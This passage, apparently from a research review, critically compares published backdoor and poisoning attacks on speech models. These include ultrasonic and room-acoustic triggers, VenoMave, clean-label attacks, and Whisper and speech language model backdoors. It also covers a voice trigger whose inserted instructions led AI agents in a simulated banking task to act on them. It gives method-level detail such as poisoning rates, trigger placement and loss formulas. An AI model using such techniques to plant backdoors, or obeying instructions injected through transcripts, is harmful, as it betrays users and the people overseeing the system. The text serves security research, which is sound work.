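Loudspeakers and microphones also impose limits. Small loudspeakers produce little bass. Zhang and colleagues note that manufacturers typically design playback devices for 20 Hz to 20 kHz. They kept their trigger within the range of an ordinary spectrogram, up to 8 kHz, so that common loudspeakers could play it.

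### An ultrasonic tone next to a phone

Koffas and colleagues tested their 21 kHz tone on a Huawei P9 Lite phone. They changed a demonstration app that recognises ten words so that it computed MFCCs and ran their small convolutional network, which they had poisoned with 80 clips containing a one-second tone. The app records one-second clips and displays a word if the model gives it a probability of at least 50 per cent.

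The team played the tone from a Lenovo T460s laptop and from Philips HTS7200 home cinema speakers. They put the phone right next to the sound source and then 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres away. At each distance they tested the tone in silence and while someone said words other than the target. They ran each experiment 15 times.

In silence, the home cinema speakers activated the backdoor in at least 13 of 15 runs at distances up to 1 metre. The laptop had a high success rate only at 0 metres. When someone spoke normally, the attack failed with both devices. It worked better when the person spoke softly or the phone was further from their mouth.

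Beside the phone, the tone was equally strong from both devices, but it weakened much faster with distance when the laptop played it. Spreading probably explains more of this drop than absorption, because air absorbs only about half a decibel per metre at this frequency. Sound from a small loudspeaker weakens by 20 dB between 5 and 50 centimetres away, while sound close to a large loudspeaker weakens more slowly.

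Koffas and colleagues attribute the failure during speech to the tone being quieter than the voice. This can't fully explain it, because a voice has little energy at 21 kHz to cover the tone. The phone also picked up the hiss of "s" sounds above 8 kHz, where the training clips were empty, so the network had never been trained to recognise the tone alongside that hiss. The tone was also weaker relative to the voice than in the poisoned clips. Recording a person speaking and adding the tone in software at several levels would show which difference mattered.

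The attack's success in silence is a different kind of result from the digital success rate, because nobody had spoken and the model wasn't mistaking one spoken word for another. This could be worse for a device's owner, since an inaudible sound would set off a command. However, the ten-word model had no label for silence, and the team doesn't report how often the app displayed the target word in a quiet room without the tone.

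Ultrasound can also reach a model that receives audio at 16 kHz if the microphone distorts it. A slightly nonlinear microphone adds a small multiple of the square of the incoming signal. If two tones at frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ arrive together, the square contains

$$2\sin(2\pi f_1t)\sin(2\pi f_2t)=\cos\!\big(2\pi(f_1-f_2)t\big)-\cos\!\big(2\pi(f_1+f_2)t\big)$$

Tones at 30 and 31 kHz create a 1 kHz tone inside the microphone, and the anti-alias filter that follows doesn't remove it. Koffas and colleagues chose not to use this effect. Zhang and colleagues describe UltraBD, a backdoor triggered by ultrasound, and say it needs an ultrasonic loudspeaker. They add that attacks with modulated ultrasound work only over short distances.

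### Simulated rooms in the training data

An attacker can't know the impulse response of every room in which a trigger might be played. They can, however, train the model on many simulated rooms. The part of the loss that plants the backdoor becomes

$$\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poison}}}\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+h*\delta),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the simulated impulse responses. The model then has to learn whatever the many distorted versions of the trigger have in common. This doesn't require control of training, because a data-only attacker can convolve the trigger with a different response for each poisoned clip.

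Zhang and colleagues generated as many room impulse responses as there were training clips. Their simulator treats each wall of a box-shaped room as a mirror and models a reflection as sound from an imaginary loudspeaker behind the wall. It randomly picks the room size, the reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

They tested the result in two offices (8.5 by 7.6 metres and 7.6 by 3.2 metres) and an apartment (6.2 by 4.4 metres), with background noise between 37 and 41 dB. In each room, a Logitech Z623 loudspeaker played 200 Speech Commands clips with the trigger mixed in, at about conversational volume. A USB microphone recorded them at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. For a test with live speech, three people read the words aloud ten times in the larger office, 1 or 2 metres from the loudspeaker, which played only the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate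 of the convolutional network, averaged over all positions, with the range in brackets.

| Attacker | Speech | Without simulated rooms (%) | With simulated rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | Recorded, trigger mixed in | 44.7 (41.0–49.5) | 86.6 (80.5–90.5) |
| Data-only | Live | 38.0 (35.0–41.0) | 68.2 (65.5–72.0) |
| Training-controlling | Recorded, trigger mixed in | 69.3 (63.0–75.5) | 88.5 (84.0–93.0) |
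| Training-controlling | Live | 42.3 (40.5–44.0) | 74.4 (73.0–76.0) |

Simulated rooms raised the success rate in every case, and raised it most on recorded speech for the attacker who controlled only the data. With simulated rooms, an attacker who controlled the training had a success rate only about 2 percentage points higher than that attacker on recorded speech and 6 points higher on live speech.

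According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeds more than 81.0 per cent of the time in physical tests. This matches the 81.05 per cent average across the 30 conditions with simulated rooms. Eighteen of those conditions used recorded speech, and none of the 12 with live speech reached 81 per cent. A figure between 65 and 76 per cent is therefore a better guide for an attacker who wants to change what a device recognises when its owner speaks.

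Distance made little difference with recorded speech. At 200 clips per position, most changes between 1 and 2 metres are within the margin of error. The trigger was part of the recording, so it weakened together with the speech. The live test doesn't show how far the trigger carries either, because its distances of 1 and 2 metres are from the loudspeaker to the person, not to the microphone.

A control without the trigger would have been useful, since this network misclassified more than a quarter of clean clips even in digital tests. But ordinary errors are unlikely to explain much of the attack's success. If the network got half of the played words wrong and spread its mistakes evenly over 29 other words, it would label fewer than 2 per cent of the played words as the target.

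Shi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this quieter trigger, reported an average success rate above 99 per cent when they played their position-independent trigger through loudspeakers. Zhang and colleagues describe the older trigger as audible and say it used environmental sounds such as a bird's chirp. Its greater loudness probably explains part of the difference. Playing both triggers at several volumes, in the same room and to the same network, would show how much success the attacker loses by using a quieter sound.

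### Background noise

Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise would stop the attack by playing white noise at 45 and 55 dB from a second loudspeaker. They used the training-controlling attack with simulated rooms. On recorded speech, its average success rate fell from 88.5 per cent without noise to 83.9 per cent at 45 dB and 82.5 per cent at 55 dB. On live speech, it fell from 74.4 per cent to 68.0 and 65.2 per cent.

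The reported trigger level of 72.5 dB below the noise was already implausible for the digital tests. In the larger office, it would put the trigger at about −32 dB, far below both the quietest audible sound and the electronic noise of any ordinary microphone, so the trigger couldn't have survived playback. Elsewhere the paper gives −7.7 dB for the training-controlling attack, which would mean a trigger of about 33 dB. With 55 dB of noise at the microphone, this trigger would be 22 dB below the noise, and an ideal detector could still find it in a one-second clip. The louder figure is therefore more believable for the playback tests.

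Lan and colleagues designed FlowMur, their optimised half-second trigger, to withstand ambient noise rather than reverberation. They call ambient noise the main source of distortion in the physical world. They added noise from 100 recordings while optimising the trigger on their surrogate model, and also mixed noise into the poisoned clips. In physical tests, with the loudspeaker or person 1 metre from the microphone, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in a quiet setting and more than 60 per cent in a noisy one. Training with noise also improved the model's recognition of clean speech in physical tests.

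This is a strong result for a clean-label attack, but it helps the attacker that the user and the loudspeaker are equally far from the microphone. If the user were closer, the trigger would be quieter relative to the speech. In digital tests, FlowMur's success began to fall when the trigger was more than 30 dB quieter than the word.

Reverberation may be a bigger obstacle than noise. In the tests of the below-noise trigger on recorded speech, leaving out the simulated rooms lowered the success rate of the attacker who controls training by 19 percentage points, while adding 55 dB of white noise lowered it by 6. That trigger consists of ripples in the spectrogram, and reflections add more ripples, so reverberation may harm it more than other triggers. FlowMur's noise training does not show whether simulated rooms would help it as much.

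### A room as the trigger

Reverberation is an obstacle for an added sound, but it can also serve as the trigger. In an attack called TrojanRoom, the trigger is a room impulse response:

$$F(x)=h*x$$

The attacker applies one room's acoustic response to some training clips. Speech in the same room should then activate the backdoor without any loudspeaker. Like a change of pitch, this trigger doesn't need to be timed to the speech, and its volume rises and falls with the voice. Mean normalisation would remove only part of the trigger, because room echoes last longer than a frame.

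The drawback is that the attacker has less control. The backdoor would respond to everyone who speaks in the right place, so a user there might soon notice that the device keeps getting things wrong. Moving the speaker or the microphone also changes the impulse response.

In *STEP*, a paper about detecting backdoors, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced TrojanRoom and six other attacks. Three of these researchers had also helped design TrojanRoom. They poisoned 20 per cent of the training data, a far higher share than in most of the keyword-spotting experiments. They then chose three of the seven attacks that they considered physically realisable: TrojanRoom, a steady tone and a natural sound. They did not choose the ultrasonic tone, which was also among the seven.

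For each attack, the team played ten triggered samples through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on an Honor Magic4 Pro, an iPhone 12 and an LG Wing. They did this for both speech commands and speaker recognition, making 180 recordings in all. On speaker recognition, every recording activated the backdoor. On speech commands, the success rate was 100 per cent for the natural sound, 90 per cent for the tone and 93.3 per cent for TrojanRoom.

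Wang and colleagues attribute the two lower figures to a slight loss of high frequencies in the air, but a single reflection that cancels part of the tone would fit the result just as well. With 30 recordings per attack, these figures amount to three failures for the tone and two for TrojanRoom, too few to rank the triggers. The recordings also aren't fully independent, because there were only ten samples per attack and task.

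The test also left out what is distinctive about TrojanRoom. The samples presumably had the trigger room's echoes added in software before the loudspeaker played them, so the phones recorded speech that had passed through two rooms, one simulated and one real:

$$y=h_{\text{meeting room}}*h_{\text{trigger}}*x+v$$

This shows that the trigger in a recording can survive playback elsewhere, but it doesn't test whether a person talking in the chosen room sets off the backdoor. The high success rate is surprising because Wang and colleagues say TrojanRoom stops working when the acoustic environment changes. Perhaps the meeting room had little echo, or the phones were so close to the loudspeaker that they picked up mostly direct sound.

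### Why success falls, and why it sometimes doesn't

The next table compares digital and physical results for each attack. The data-only attackers changed labels in every case except FlowMur.

| Trigger | Attacker | Digital success (%) | Playback success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone (Koffas and colleagues) | Data-only | Close to 100 | Above 80 in silence, up to 1 m; failed during normal speech |
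| Position-independent sound (Shi and colleagues) | Training-controlling | Above 99 on average | Above 99 on average |
| Below-noise trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Data-only | 99.7 | 86.6 recorded speech; 68.2 live speech |
| Below-noise trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Training-controlling | 99.3 | 88.5 recorded speech; 74.4 live speech |
| FlowMur (Lan and colleagues) | Data-only | 99.8 | Above 80 in quiet; above 60 in noise |
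| Natural sound (Wang and colleagues) | Data-only | 100 | 100 |
| Tone (Wang and colleagues) | Data-only | 99.2 | 90 commands; 100 speakers |
| TrojanRoom (Wang and colleagues) | Data-only | 97.9 | 93.3 commands; 100 speakers |

Digital success rates hardly predict physical ones. The rates for the below-noise trigger and the natural sound differ by less than a percentage point in software, but by more than 11 points on recorded speech played aloud. A digital success rate near 100 per cent doesn't show how much distortion a trigger would tolerate. Wang and colleagues also give only one digital figure per attack and don't say which task it is for, so comparisons in their rows are less exact than in the others.

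Much of the pattern depends on whether the speech and the trigger came from the same loudspeaker. If they did, the room changed both in the same way, and their relative loudness stayed as the attacker had set it. Wang and colleagues tested only this case, and Zhang and colleagues got their best results with it. This setup resembles photographing a print of a doctored image. It is less threatening for keyword spotting, since the attacker could usually play the target word instead. In the live tests, the person's loudness and position varied independently of the trigger, and the same trigger lost another 14 to 18 points.

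*BadNets* tested an image trigger physically with one photograph of a Post-it on a sign, and the attack worked. The Post-it is attached to the sign, but a played audio trigger comes from a separate source and takes a different route through the room from the speech. An attacker can compensate by making the trigger louder or by simulating rooms, and the data-only results suggest that simulated rooms recover about half of the loss on live speech.

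### Commercial wake words

All of these tests used models that researchers had trained and poisoned themselves. The phone app comes closest to a product, but Koffas and colleagues had replaced its model and changed its preprocessing. Their test shows that an ordinary phone can pick up the tone, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have planted the backdoor in a manufacturer's wake-word detector. Wang and colleagues cite another attack, CuckooAttack, as practical against real-world speech recognition systems, but those systems transcribe speech rather than listen for a single phrase.

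Poisoning a commercial wake-word model would require getting altered recordings into the manufacturer's training data. Research on a public dataset skips this step, so it can't show how many recordings a company accepts from outsiders, how it checks them or how often it retrains the model. Poisoning the same share of clips that worked on 20,000 public recordings may also mean altering a very large number of files in a company's collection.

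The effect of the device's own processing is also unknown. Many smart speakers combine several microphones to favour sound from the direction of the person talking, which would weaken a trigger from elsewhere in the room. Automatic volume control could weaken it further when someone talks loudly. Echo cancellation removes sound that the device is playing, so it would probably have little effect on a trigger from a separate loudspeaker, but it could weaken one hidden in music streamed to the device.

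A wake-word detector also differs from the models in these experiments because it only decides whether it heard its phrase. A larger model may then check the result before the device responds. An attacker could want the trigger to wake the device or to stop it from waking, and tests with ten or thirty words measure neither. A trigger that fools the small model on the device might not fool the larger one, unless both were trained on the same poisoned recordings.

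Outside researchers can buy a smart speaker and play sounds to it, but they can't plant a backdoor in its model without access to the training data. A manufacturer could run the whole experiment by poisoning a private copy of its training data, training the model on it as usual, and playing the trigger to the finished device while people talk.

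## Experiments on systems that transcribe or interpret whole sentences

A keyword spotter picks one label from a short list, while a transcription system has to produce a string of words of unknown length from a recording with many more frames than words. At 100 frames a second, a three-second recording of "three eight two" has about 300 frames and three words. The training file gives only the text, without marking where "eight" begins and ends, so the training program has to work that out.

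Poisoning is more complicated when the label is a transcript. If an attacker relabels a one-second clip as "go", the new label applies to the whole clip, but if they change one word of a transcript, the effect on any given audio frame depends on how the system matches frames to words. The attacker also has more options, since they can change a word, add a phrase or replace the whole sentence.

### Matching frames to words

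Older recognisers, known as hybrid systems, match frames to words explicitly. They treat each word as a fixed sequence of short states, perhaps three for "nine". A neural network estimates the probability of each state in each frame. A hidden Markov model, which describes which states and words can follow one another, then finds the most likely sequence of states for the recording. To label the frames, the training program first divides each recording evenly among the states of its transcript. It trains a network on these rough labels, uses the network to improve them, and trains again.

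Newer systems have no labelled frames. A transducer goes through the recording in order and at each point either outputs the next item or moves on to the next frame. Its training adds up the probability of every possible matching $a$ that produces the correct output $y$ from the recording $x$:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a\in A(y)}P(a\mid x)$$

Encoder-decoder models such as Whisper use one network, the encoder, to turn the recording into a sequence of vectors. Another network, the decoder, writes the text piece by piece, using attention to pick out the relevant vectors:

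$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x)$$

In both designs, the loss is the negative log probability of the whole output. An attacker can alter the transcript, but training determines which sounds the model associates with the altered words.

### Making a recogniser mishear one recording

*VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) is the main poisoning attack on hybrid recognisers. It alters the training data so that the finished recogniser mistranscribes one chosen recording, for example hearing "nine" when the speaker says "eight". The recording is unchanged. This is data poisoning but not a backdoor, because the attacker has no trigger, such as an added sound or a voice change, that would produce the same error in other recordings.

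The attack breaks the word down into frames. Suppose the recording has six frames, which a clean model assigns to the five states of "eight". The attacker needs the network to assign all six to the three states of "nine", in an order that the hidden Markov model allows. Of the several possible sequences, the attacker chooses one in which each state appears about as often as in real recordings of "nine", because the hidden Markov model gives such a sequence a higher probability. Changing the word then becomes six smaller tasks, such as making the network assign a frame from the first state of "eight" to the first state of "nine".

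For each task, the attacker takes training frames that already belong to the state they want the classifier to predict and changes how those frames sound, but leaves the transcripts the same. The attacker alters more frames when the original state is more common, because ordinary examples of that state pull the classifier back towards the correct answer.

The altered frames work by surrounding the target frame in the network's feature space. The last layer of the network is linear: it gives a frame with features $\phi$ the score $w_k\cdot\phi+b_k$ for state $k$. Suppose the network assigns every poisoned frame $p$ to the wanted state $Z$. Then for any weighted average of those frames, with non-negative weights $\lambda_p$ that add up to 1,

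$$(w_Z-w_k)\cdot\sum_p\lambda_p\phi_p+(b_Z-b_k)=\sum_p\lambda_p\big[(w_Z-w_k)\cdot\phi_p+(b_Z-b_k)\big]>0$$

The wanted state therefore also scores highest at every point between the poisoned frames. A linear model that classifies the poisoned frames correctly must then misclassify the frame they surround, as Feng, Hebbar and colleagues (2023) summarise in *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

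To put the target frame $x_\tau$ at the centre, the attacker adjusts the $P$ poisoned frames $x_p$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\big\lVert\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau)-\frac1P\sum_{p}\Phi^{(m)}(x_p)\big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau)\big\rVert^2}$$

Here $\Phi^{(m)}$ gives the features computed by the $m$th of $M$ surrogate networks, which stand in for the victim's.

VenoMave adapts an idea from attacks on image classifiers, which mostly assumed that the victim would keep a pretrained network's features and retrain only its last layer, so the attacker could know the feature space in advance. A speech recogniser trained from scratch learns new features each time, and the poisoned frames influence them. VenoMave therefore trains new surrogate models on the latest poisoned data in every round before adjusting the frames again.

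#### Results on digits and commands

The main experiments used TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digit sequences with 8,623 training recordings. Aghakhani and colleagues picked 30 recordings of single digits and a random wrong digit for each. The table shows how many of the 30 attacks succeeded. Except where noted, the attacker altered about 25 seconds of audio.

| Condition | Attack success (%) |
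|---|---|
| 6 seconds altered, in 96 files | 23.3 |
| 16 seconds altered, in 248 files | 76.7 |
| 25 seconds altered, in 388 files | 86.7 |
| 49 seconds altered, in 694 files | 83.3 |
| Victim uses a different network, different training settings or both | 80.0–86.7 |
| Victim trains on speakers the attacker doesn't have | 86.7 |
| Victim trains on those speakers and the attacker's | 80.0 |
| Chosen recording played in simulated rooms | 33.3–73.3 |

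Each recording counts for 3.3 percentage points, so most of the differences between 80 and 87 per cent could be due to chance. Clean accuracy fell from 98.8 to 97.8 per cent in the main test.

The paper gives a poisoning rate of 0.17 per cent, measured as the altered share of the total playing time. The 25 altered seconds were spread over 388 files, or 4.5 per cent of the training recordings. Poisoning rates in keyword spotting are based on the number of files, so 4.5 per cent is the figure to compare with them.

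The published procedure trains a test model after each round and stops as soon as that model makes the intended mistake, which could favour lucky training runs. The tests with other networks and settings are a useful check on this because they trained new models on the finished poisoned data, and the success rate hardly changed. In these tests, the attacker still knew how the victim would build the hidden Markov model.

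The method also worked on Speech Commands, with a larger network and 35 words. Aghakhani and colleagues attacked 15 recordings and altered an average of 117 seconds of audio (0.14 per cent of the total) across about 1,400 clips (1.7 per cent of the training files). They report a success rate of 80 per cent, or 12 of the 15, but their individual results appear to show four failures, which would make it 73 per cent.

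These experiments don't show how well the attack changes a word inside a sentence. The paper illustrates the method by turning "382" into "392", but all the chosen recordings contained a single word. The team also didn't test whether the recogniser would mishear a new recording of the same person saying "eight". If the attack works only on the chosen recording, someone has to feed that recording to the device, and they could usually play "nine" instead.

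#### Were the altered recordings still clean?

Twenty-three people transcribed poisoned recordings from 12 successful attacks and got the original words for 87.1 per cent of the recordings. The added noise was only about 2 dB weaker than the speech in the altered frames, though these frames totalled less than a tenth of a second per file on average. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recordings can't count as clean-label, and add that the image attacks they built on had no similar test with people.

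The team also tried to hide the changes using a model of human hearing. Limiting the changes to 30 dB above the estimated hearing threshold halved the attack success rate to 43.3 per cent. It didn't make the original words easier to recognise, and listeners identified them in 85 per cent of these recordings. The test measured only whether people recognised the words, so the noise may have sounded suspicious even when they did.

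VenoMave was tested on an older type of recogniser. Its digit networks had between 55,000 and 100,000 weights, whereas the smallest Whisper model has 39 million. The attack also depends on frame states, which transducers and encoder-decoder models don't have. An attacker could still try to surround a chosen recording with poisoned examples in a newer model's feature space, but would need a different way to break the output into smaller tasks.

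### A clean-label backdoor in a transducer

In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) attacked a spoken language understanding (SLU) system, a transducer that interprets commands. They used Fluent Speech Commands, a set of 30,043 short utterances. For each utterance, the model outputs an action, an object and a location, such as "activate", "lights" and "kitchen". The attacker wants the sound of a short car horn to change the model's output from "activate" to "deactivate". The output is a sequence, but it always has the same three slots, so the task is closer to keyword spotting than to free transcription.

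Clean-label poisoning usually fails because the model can already recognise the poisoned example without learning the trigger. Li Xinyuan and colleagues borrowed a solution from image classification. The attacker takes utterances that mean "deactivate" and adds slight noise that makes a proxy model trained on clean data classify them as "activate". The attacker then adds the horn and keeps the "deactivate" label. The noise raises the loss on these examples, and the model can reduce that loss by associating the horn with "deactivate".

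The attack assumes that noise designed for the proxy will also mislead the victim's model. To make this likely, Li Xinyuan and colleagues allow the attacker to know the victim's architecture and training procedure, but not the random seed. The attacker still changes only the data.

They also ranked the "deactivate" utterances by how badly the proxy did on them, and poisoned the hardest ones first. The table compares this with choosing utterances at random and with ordinary dirty-label poisoning. The percentages in the first column are of eligible utterances, meaning those labelled "deactivate" for the clean-label attacks and "activate" for the dirty-label attack.

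| Eligible utterances poisoned | Dirty-label: success (%) | Clean-label, random choice: success (%) | Clean-label, hardest first: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7 | 1.8 | 80.8 |
| 2% | 99.5 | 0.8 | 84.3 |
| 5% | 94.7 | 21.0 | 79.5 |
| 10% | 99.7 | 97.0 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 97.6 | 94.3 | 99.7 |

The best result at a low poisoning rate was 99.3 per cent success, with 1.5 per cent of the eligible utterances poisoned. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues repeated that attack with ten random seeds, success averaged 71.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. The average is the better guide because they chose to repeat this attack after seeing its high success rate. At 10 per cent poisoning, ten runs averaged 93.5 per cent and none fell below 87.9 per cent. The variation between seeds also makes the first three rows of the table, which seem to come from single runs, weak evidence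 for how much the ranking helps.

With 20 per cent of the eligible utterances poisoned, the horn worked best at the start of the utterance, where the attack succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.9 per cent at the end and 6.0 per cent at random positions. With 10 per cent poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time for all three placements, so chance again plays a large part. Li Xinyuan and colleagues point out that the action is also the first item in the output. A transducer that has already output "activate" can't change it when a horn sounds later. In keyword spotting, by contrast, LSTMs were easiest to attack with a tone at the end of the clip.

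The horn also had to be loud enough relative to the speech. When it was 30 dB below the speech in both training and testing, the attack succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but at 40 dB below, it succeeded only 3.8 per cent.

### Sounds that Whisper transcribes as commands

Bartolini and colleagues took their triggers from keyword-spotting attacks that used everyday sounds, but their attack leaves the spoken words in the transcript and adds a phrase. For a recording of "Come here" with an added finger snap, the poisoned transcript also contains "Reboot". An attacker who wanted a keyword spotter to detect "forward" and "stop" would have to poison each word separately, whereas Whisper can learn to output "Move forward and stop" in response to one sound.

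In the attack scenario, a developer fine-tunes Whisper to control a robotic vehicle in a laboratory, using a dataset that the attacker has published. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Seven people each recorded 100 instructions. After setting some recordings aside for testing and adding noisy copies, the researchers had 1,700 training files. They combined five triggers (a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and two lengths of a forklift alarm) with five phrases and four poisoning rates, and fine-tuned the smallest Whisper model 500 times.

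When about 85 training files (5 per cent) were poisoned, the attack succeeded around 90 per cent of the time if the trigger came before or after speech. Most triggers also worked without speech. The exception was the sound of a hydraulic lift, which succeeded barely 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it resembled the industrial noise in the clean training files. On clean speech, the word error rate (missing, added and wrong words as a share of the words spoken) changed by less than half a percentage point.

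Longer phrases were not clearly harder to plant, possibly because each piece of text in an encoder-decoder model's output depends on the text already written. Once the decoder has produced "Move forward", it can easily predict the rest without further help from the trigger.

The attack also fits easily with fine-tuning, which normally teaches a model to connect sounds with text. The trigger has its own frames, so the added phrase can match them without competing with the speech. This explanation assumes that the phrase and trigger are at the same end of the example. The paper's diagram and formula show this, but its pseudocode puts the phrase at the opposite end, probably by mistake.

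Bartolini and colleagues used 8 to 12 recordings of each trigger, so the model had to learn a kind of sound instead of one waveform. This improves on the keyword experiments that mixed the same rain recording into every clip. A stricter test would use trigger recordings that were not in the training data, but the paper does not mention setting any aside.

### Which part of a speech language model learns the trigger

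Speech language models connect an audio encoder to a large language model, so one system can transcribe speech and answer questions about it. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested a system with three trainable parts. The encoder turns sound into vectors, a small connector converts these into the format the language model uses for text, and adapters make limited adjustments to the language model, whose own weights stay fixed.

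The trigger was a typewriter click lasting 220 milliseconds, as loud as the speech. The attacker altered the labels of 5 to 10 per cent of the training examples, depending on the task. The click was meant to make the model describe any speaker as angry, female or 25 years old, or transcribe any speech as "This is a malicious sentence." Across four encoders and the four tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 90.76 to 99.41 per cent. The paper's text and table give slightly different figures for gender and age, all between 93 and 96 per cent. Performance on clean speech stayed close to normal in most cases, though gender accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.0 per cent.

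One click at a random position was enough to change the predicted emotion, gender or age, but neither one click nor three in a row could replace a transcript. Replacing it worked only when the click recurred about once a second throughout the recording. This makes sense because the attacker wants to suppress every word of the sentence, and all the speech in the recording is evidence for the correct transcript. Bartolini and colleagues needed only one sound, but their attack added words to the transcript without changing the spoken ones. The comparison only suggests that adding words is easier than replacing them, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the model and the loudness of the trigger.

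To locate the backdoor, Fortier and colleagues trained some parts of the system on poisoned data and kept others clean. They ran these tests on transcription and emotion recognition, using the WavLM encoder. For the last three rows of the table, they froze one part taken from a fully poisoned system and trained the rest on clean data.

| What met the poisoned data | Transcription: success (%) | Emotion: success (%) |
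|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Connector and adapters | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Encoder and adapters | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Encoder and connector | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Encoder only | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| Connector only | 59.0 | 95.9 |
| Adapters only | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| Encoder, reused in a clean system | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Connector, reused in a clean system | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Adapters, reused in a clean system | 0.0 | 17.2 |

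The encoder could carry either backdoor by itself, but neither the connector nor the adapters could do so reliably alone. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the encoder is central to learning a backdoor. It isn't essential, since the connector and adapters together still exceeded 90 per cent with a clean encoder. Its importance may be partly due to its size. The team trained 15 encoder layers, which at the stated width have roughly 190 million weights in total, far more than adapters normally have.

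The results for the reused encoder matter most in practice, because developers often build on an encoder that someone else has published. The emotion backdoor survived almost intact, while the transcription backdoor disappeared. (The 17 to 19 per cent for the other two parts means little, because a clean model already called 14 per cent of the recordings angry.) The emotion backdoor probably survived because the encoder makes speech with a click resemble angry speech, and the new connector learns to pass that signal on from the angry speech in the clean recordings. The malicious sentence never occurs in the clean transcripts, so the new parts don't learn to produce it.

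The zero success rate for transcription with the reused encoder does not prove that such a backdoor can never spread through an encoder. That encoder had been trained together with its connector and adapters, so its signal for the trigger may have worked only with those parts. When only the encoder was trained on poisoned data, the backdoor had to work with a clean connector and adapters, and it succeeded 95.9 per cent of the time. Fortier and colleagues did not reuse that encoder in a new system.

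### A person's own voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* describes a backdoor that responds to one person's natural voice. The model transcribes other people normally, but when the target speaks, it outputs text the attacker chose. The attacker controls the fine-tuning and has some public recordings of the target, but needs no access to the device or the room afterward.

This works because a recogniser's encoder retains information about who is speaking, even though transcription doesn't require it. A simple classifier using the encoder's output vectors could distinguish the target from other people with about 98 per cent accuracy.

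In the main test, the model was supposed to replace a well-known actor's words with a fixed phrase. Whisper-medium did so for 90.2 per cent of her recordings, and Parakeet, another speech recogniser, for 97.0 per cent. For other speakers, the phrase appeared in 1.7 per cent of recordings on Whisper-medium and none on Parakeet. All the test recordings were real speech from sessions not used in training.

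The headline figure for Whisper-medium comes from the voice that worked best. Four other actors activated the backdoor in 49.9 to 67.7 per cent of their recordings on average. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points even for the main voice. The tests show that a natural voice can be a trigger, but not that an attacker can rely on any person's voice to work.

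The attack also increased errors on clean speech. Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent on one set of recordings unrelated to the fine-tuning, which users might well notice. Parakeet's rose by at most 1.6 points on any of three sets. Two audio language models were less selective, producing the attacker's phrase in 19 and 26 per cent of recordings in one set of clean speech, although the target wasn't speaking.

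People with voices similar to the target's sometimes activated the backdoor. For one target, the phrase appeared in 10.9 per cent of recordings from the 16 most similar voices in the test. In the keyword-spotting attack that used converted voices, the networks might have learned traces of the conversion software instead of the voice. *You Are the Trigger* tested real recordings, so its results show that a model can learn the voice itself, but they don't establish what the keyword spotters had learned.

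More complicated changes succeeded less often. A version that reversed the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing "not" succeeded in 35 per cent of suitable recordings. A version that added an instruction to the transcript succeeded in 93.2 per cent on Whisper-medium. When the researchers passed these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated banking task, the agents carried out the instruction 48 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. Unlike a keyword spotter, which can only select one of the commands its designers provided, a transcription system can output any text, and other software may act on it.

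### Keyword-spotting findings in larger models

Keyword experiments showed that adding a sound and changing labels creates a reliable backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. This largely holds for Whisper and the speech language model too. Pretraining on large amounts of clean speech didn't protect either model. Whisper learned from more than half a million hours of recordings, but the attacker needed to alter only about 85 files in the small fine-tuning dataset. A similar number of clips was enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a 7 kHz tone in a convolutional keyword spotter.

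Longer triggers work better against whole-sentence systems too, as they did in the keyword experiments, at least when the attacker wants to replace a transcript. Voice triggers also still work, and they have become more practical because the large recognisers responded to a person's unaltered speech, whereas the attackers in the keyword experiments had to convert each recording first.

The 21 kHz tone doesn't carry over, because Whisper takes audio sampled at 16 kHz, which is too low to represent it.

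It is still unclear whether a backdoor in a large model works only when the trigger is in the same position as in training. Backdoors in some keyword spotters failed when the attacker moved a trigger that had always been in the same place during training. Fortier and colleagues placed their click at random, and Bartolini and colleagues placed their trigger sometimes before the speech and sometimes after it. Neither team trained with the trigger in one place and tested it in another.

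Clean-label poisoning is also untested on these pretrained models. The transducer experiments confirm that it needs more poisoned data than dirty-label poisoning unless the attacker chooses examples carefully, but that transducer and VenoMave's recognisers were trained from scratch. All the attacks described here on pretrained models altered transcripts or other labels.

None of these experiments used a real loudspeaker and microphone. The voice backdoor still worked 83.5 per cent of the time with moderate simulated reverberation and 81.4 per cent with added noise. When the researchers limited the audio to the frequencies of a telephone line, its average success rate fell to 53.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 49 points across three training runs. The backdoor must have worked well in some of those runs and almost never in others.

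## Tests of defences, including those designed for images

Most published tests of defences against speech backdoors are run by the people who designed the attack. They choose the defences, the settings and the network, and their attack looks stronger if the defences fail. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that their below-noise trigger, a faint pattern of ripples across the spectrogram, got past all five defences they tried. But they show results for only one network per defence, and not always the same one. Researchers who design a defence have the opposite incentive, and they choose which attacks to test it on and how to set up the competing defences.

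### Reconstructing a small trigger

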